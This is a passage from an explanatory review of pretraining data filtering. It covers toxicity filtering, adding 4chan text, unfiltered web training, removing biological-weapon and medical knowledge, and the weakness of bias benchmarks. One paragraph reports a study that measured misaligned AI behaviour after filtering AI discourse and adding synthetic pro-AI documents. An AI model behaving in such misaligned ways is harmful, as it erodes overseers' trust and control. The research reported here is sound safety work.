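Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found another drawback. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile. Removing more of the toxic text made the models write less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it, even after further training on that task. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on a corpus with its least toxic documents removed.

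Filtering also reduced general knowledge. Removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.3 left 61% of C4 and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, though Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of text may explain the drop. Removing only the documents that scored above 0.95 left 98% of the text and barely changed performance.

They also removed whole sources from The Pile. Removing the books, about 7% of the text, reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the text, raised it by 4.2%. Wikipedia seems to have diluted the effect of the other text, though few annotators would flag many of its articles.

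### The case for keeping toxic text

If a model needs examples of toxicity to recognise it, it may also need them to learn to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding enough text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the mixture.

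They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Prompting means telling the model to be respectful. Supervised tuning trains it on example answers, and preference tuning trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. Steering finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts those numbers away from the toxic side as the model writes.

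The table gives the average toxicity, out of 100, of text generated from ToxiGen prompts, many of which are hostile to particular groups. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text.

| Correction after training | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
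| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which the corrections could act on without changing much else. As evidence, simple classifiers using the model's internal activations were about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text when the model had been trained on 4chan.

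The size of the advantage depends on the test. On a second set of prompts, strong steering of the C4 model brought toxicity down to 13.3 with a loss of 2.88. Medium steering of the 4chan model brought it to 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, so the 4chan model had no advantage at about the same loss. The benefit from steering also shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text.

Li and colleagues' result undermines the assumption that a cleaner corpus always gives a cleaner finished model, though a developer who releases a model without any correction would still be better off with the cleaner corpus. Concluding that web corpora need more abuse would be a stretch. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a 10% share of 4chan text is extreme. Li and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective and did not test for stereotypes.

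Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto challenged filtering more broadly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), reporting that with enough computing power, it may be best not to filter at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often going through the same text many times.

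The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well when trained on the raw sample as when trained on four of the five filtered versions. With long enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw sample than on any of the five. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the larger models too.

Small experiments can therefore point the wrong way, which is a reason for caution about Trhlik and colleagues' results as well.

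Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw web text could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with a trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,700 times fewer. Most developers therefore still have good reason to filter for quality.

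These results do not show that bias is harmless. The five filters selected for English, low repetition and other signs of quality, and the researchers measured success mainly by loss on web pages and educational text. If those pages contain a gender imbalance, a model that reproduces it will have a lower loss. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some text could do real damage, such as falsehoods that look just like good writing, but they found little of it in Common Crawl. A well-written prejudiced essay would be similarly hard for a model to discount.

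Their explanation of the scrambled documents is also relevant to bias. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are connected. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to connect "engineer" with "he" from text that makes no statement about engineers.

### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering has worked much better at keeping a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, even if someone later tried to teach it to them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

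Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A second version, used in the final stage, sent the documents matching that rule to a classifier and restored those it classified as safe. The classifier was trained partly on documents labelled by experts.

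Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on those topics, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results.

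Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents about medicine with hiding only the medical tokens within each document.

When whole documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Hiding tokens instead reduced its performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

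Mistakes in the labels did matter. Rathi and Radford started with a classifier that was wrong about 11% of tokens and flipped some of its labels at random. If the share flipped is r, the new error rate is:

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate to about 19%. Even small increases made filtering much less effective. But a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, though with some loss in performance.

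Coarse labels were less of a problem. A classifier trained on a language model's labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than one trained on labels for individual tokens. This is encouraging for human annotation, because labelling a corpus word by word would be too laborious.

### Why prejudice is harder to remove than medicine

Medical knowledge is easier to filter out than gender stereotypes because it has its own vocabulary. A document that never mentions a disease, drug, symptom or body part is unlikely to teach a model much about treating patients, so a filter can search for those terms. But a model can learn a gender stereotype entirely from very common words such as "he", "she", "nurse" and "engineer".

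Deleting most of the relevant documents also has very different effects. Suppose 20 documents explain how to treat a rare disease and a filter catches 19 of them. The model has one document left to learn from. Now take the earlier example of 1,000 engineers' biographies, 850 of them about men, and add 20 essays arguing that engineering is a man's job. If every text contains "the engineer said that", followed by "he" in the essays, the share of "he" is:

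(850 + 20) / (1,000 + 20) = 85.3%

Removing all 20 essays lowers it to 85.0%. The essays may do more harm than this count suggests, because they state the stereotype outright. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting 3.39% of sentences lowered measured bias. But most of the association comes from the biographies, and a careful annotator would not flag any of them.

The aims also differ. A developer who removes medical text wants the model to be ignorant of medicine, and can check by giving it a medical exam. A developer who removes prejudice against Muslims still wants the model to know about Muslims, and to recognise the prejudice when a user asks about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens hidden learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that such a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That doesn't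 work for toxicity, because the model has seen the same words in harmless contexts.

This difference also limits how well an aggressive filtering threshold can make up for bad labels. Removing too much biology is acceptable if the model can learn the rest of science from other documents, but removing too much suspected prejudice takes away text by and about the groups the developer is trying to protect. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter in effect used such a threshold, and the model became disproportionately worse at predicting text about women and text in African American English.

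A bigger model would not help if annotators systematically misjudged a dialect, because removing the text they flagged would leave the model little of that dialect to learn from.

The way people write about AI is another diffuse target for filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained with and without discussion of AI. Both corpora also included synthetic documents that portray AI positively. The two kinds of model differed on tests of misaligned behaviour, but the gap largely disappeared after later tuning, so filtering turned out to be unnecessary in that setting. It is not known whether tuning would also cancel the effect of filtering out social prejudice. The answer matters because people mostly use tuned models.

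### What bias benchmarks miss

The experiments mostly measured something other than bias.

| Experiment | Largest model or corpus | Change to the training text | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | 100 million words | Deleted 3.39% of sentences | Preference for stereotyped sentences |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | Removed up to 78% of documents | Toxic output, and loss on text by or about different groups |
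| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Removed up to 39% of C4 for toxicity | Toxic output, recognising toxicity, question answering |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Added 4chan text, up to 25% | Toxic output |
| Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Removed up to 98% of text for quality | Loss and general ability |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage | Biology and general knowledge |
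| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Removed medical documents or tokens | Medical and other knowledge |

Only the smallest models were tested for stereotypes, and such tests are weak. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure how often a model prefers the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal score. A model that chooses at random will therefore score about 50%, as will one that always prefers the stereotype about women and always rejects the one about old people, if the benchmark has equal numbers of each. With 1,500 sentence pairs, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the margin is wider for a single group because its score is based on fewer pairs.

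Trhlik and colleagues report that the two benchmarks don't agree closely, which is one reason they averaged the scores. They also cite research in which scores on this kind of test correlated only to a limited extent with bias in practical tasks. A model could stop preferring stereotyped sentences and still rate a woman's job application lower than a man's. The small models in their study were not capable enough for more realistic tests.

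Automatic toxicity scores have a different problem, because the scorer may share the filter's mistakes. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the models' output, so they also had at least three people rate each output text. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very toxic were false positives. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", so lowering the score further would have meant teaching the model to avoid the word.

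Comparing a model's loss on text about different groups avoids the need for a toxicity scorer, but it can hide severe bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that check a model's output before anyone sees it. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, and a text has n tokens, then:

largest possible rise in loss per token = −ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter lets through all texts about men but only one in a hundred about women. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss on those about women rises by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046, which would be hard to notice next to the original loss of 3.414 on sentences about female actors. But if half of the model's texts were about women before filtering, only about 1% would be afterwards. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but that a small gap is not evidence of fairness.

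These tests miss much of what worries people about web corpora. None of the experiments in the table measured whether filtering changed a model's political slant, or how often it mentioned people from Nigeria when a question didn't name a country. The stereotype tests were in English, and Trhlik and colleagues point out that the versions in other languages are very limited and leave out languages with little text online. A developer who filtered a corpus in Bengali or Hausa would have little way to tell whether the resulting model was less biased.
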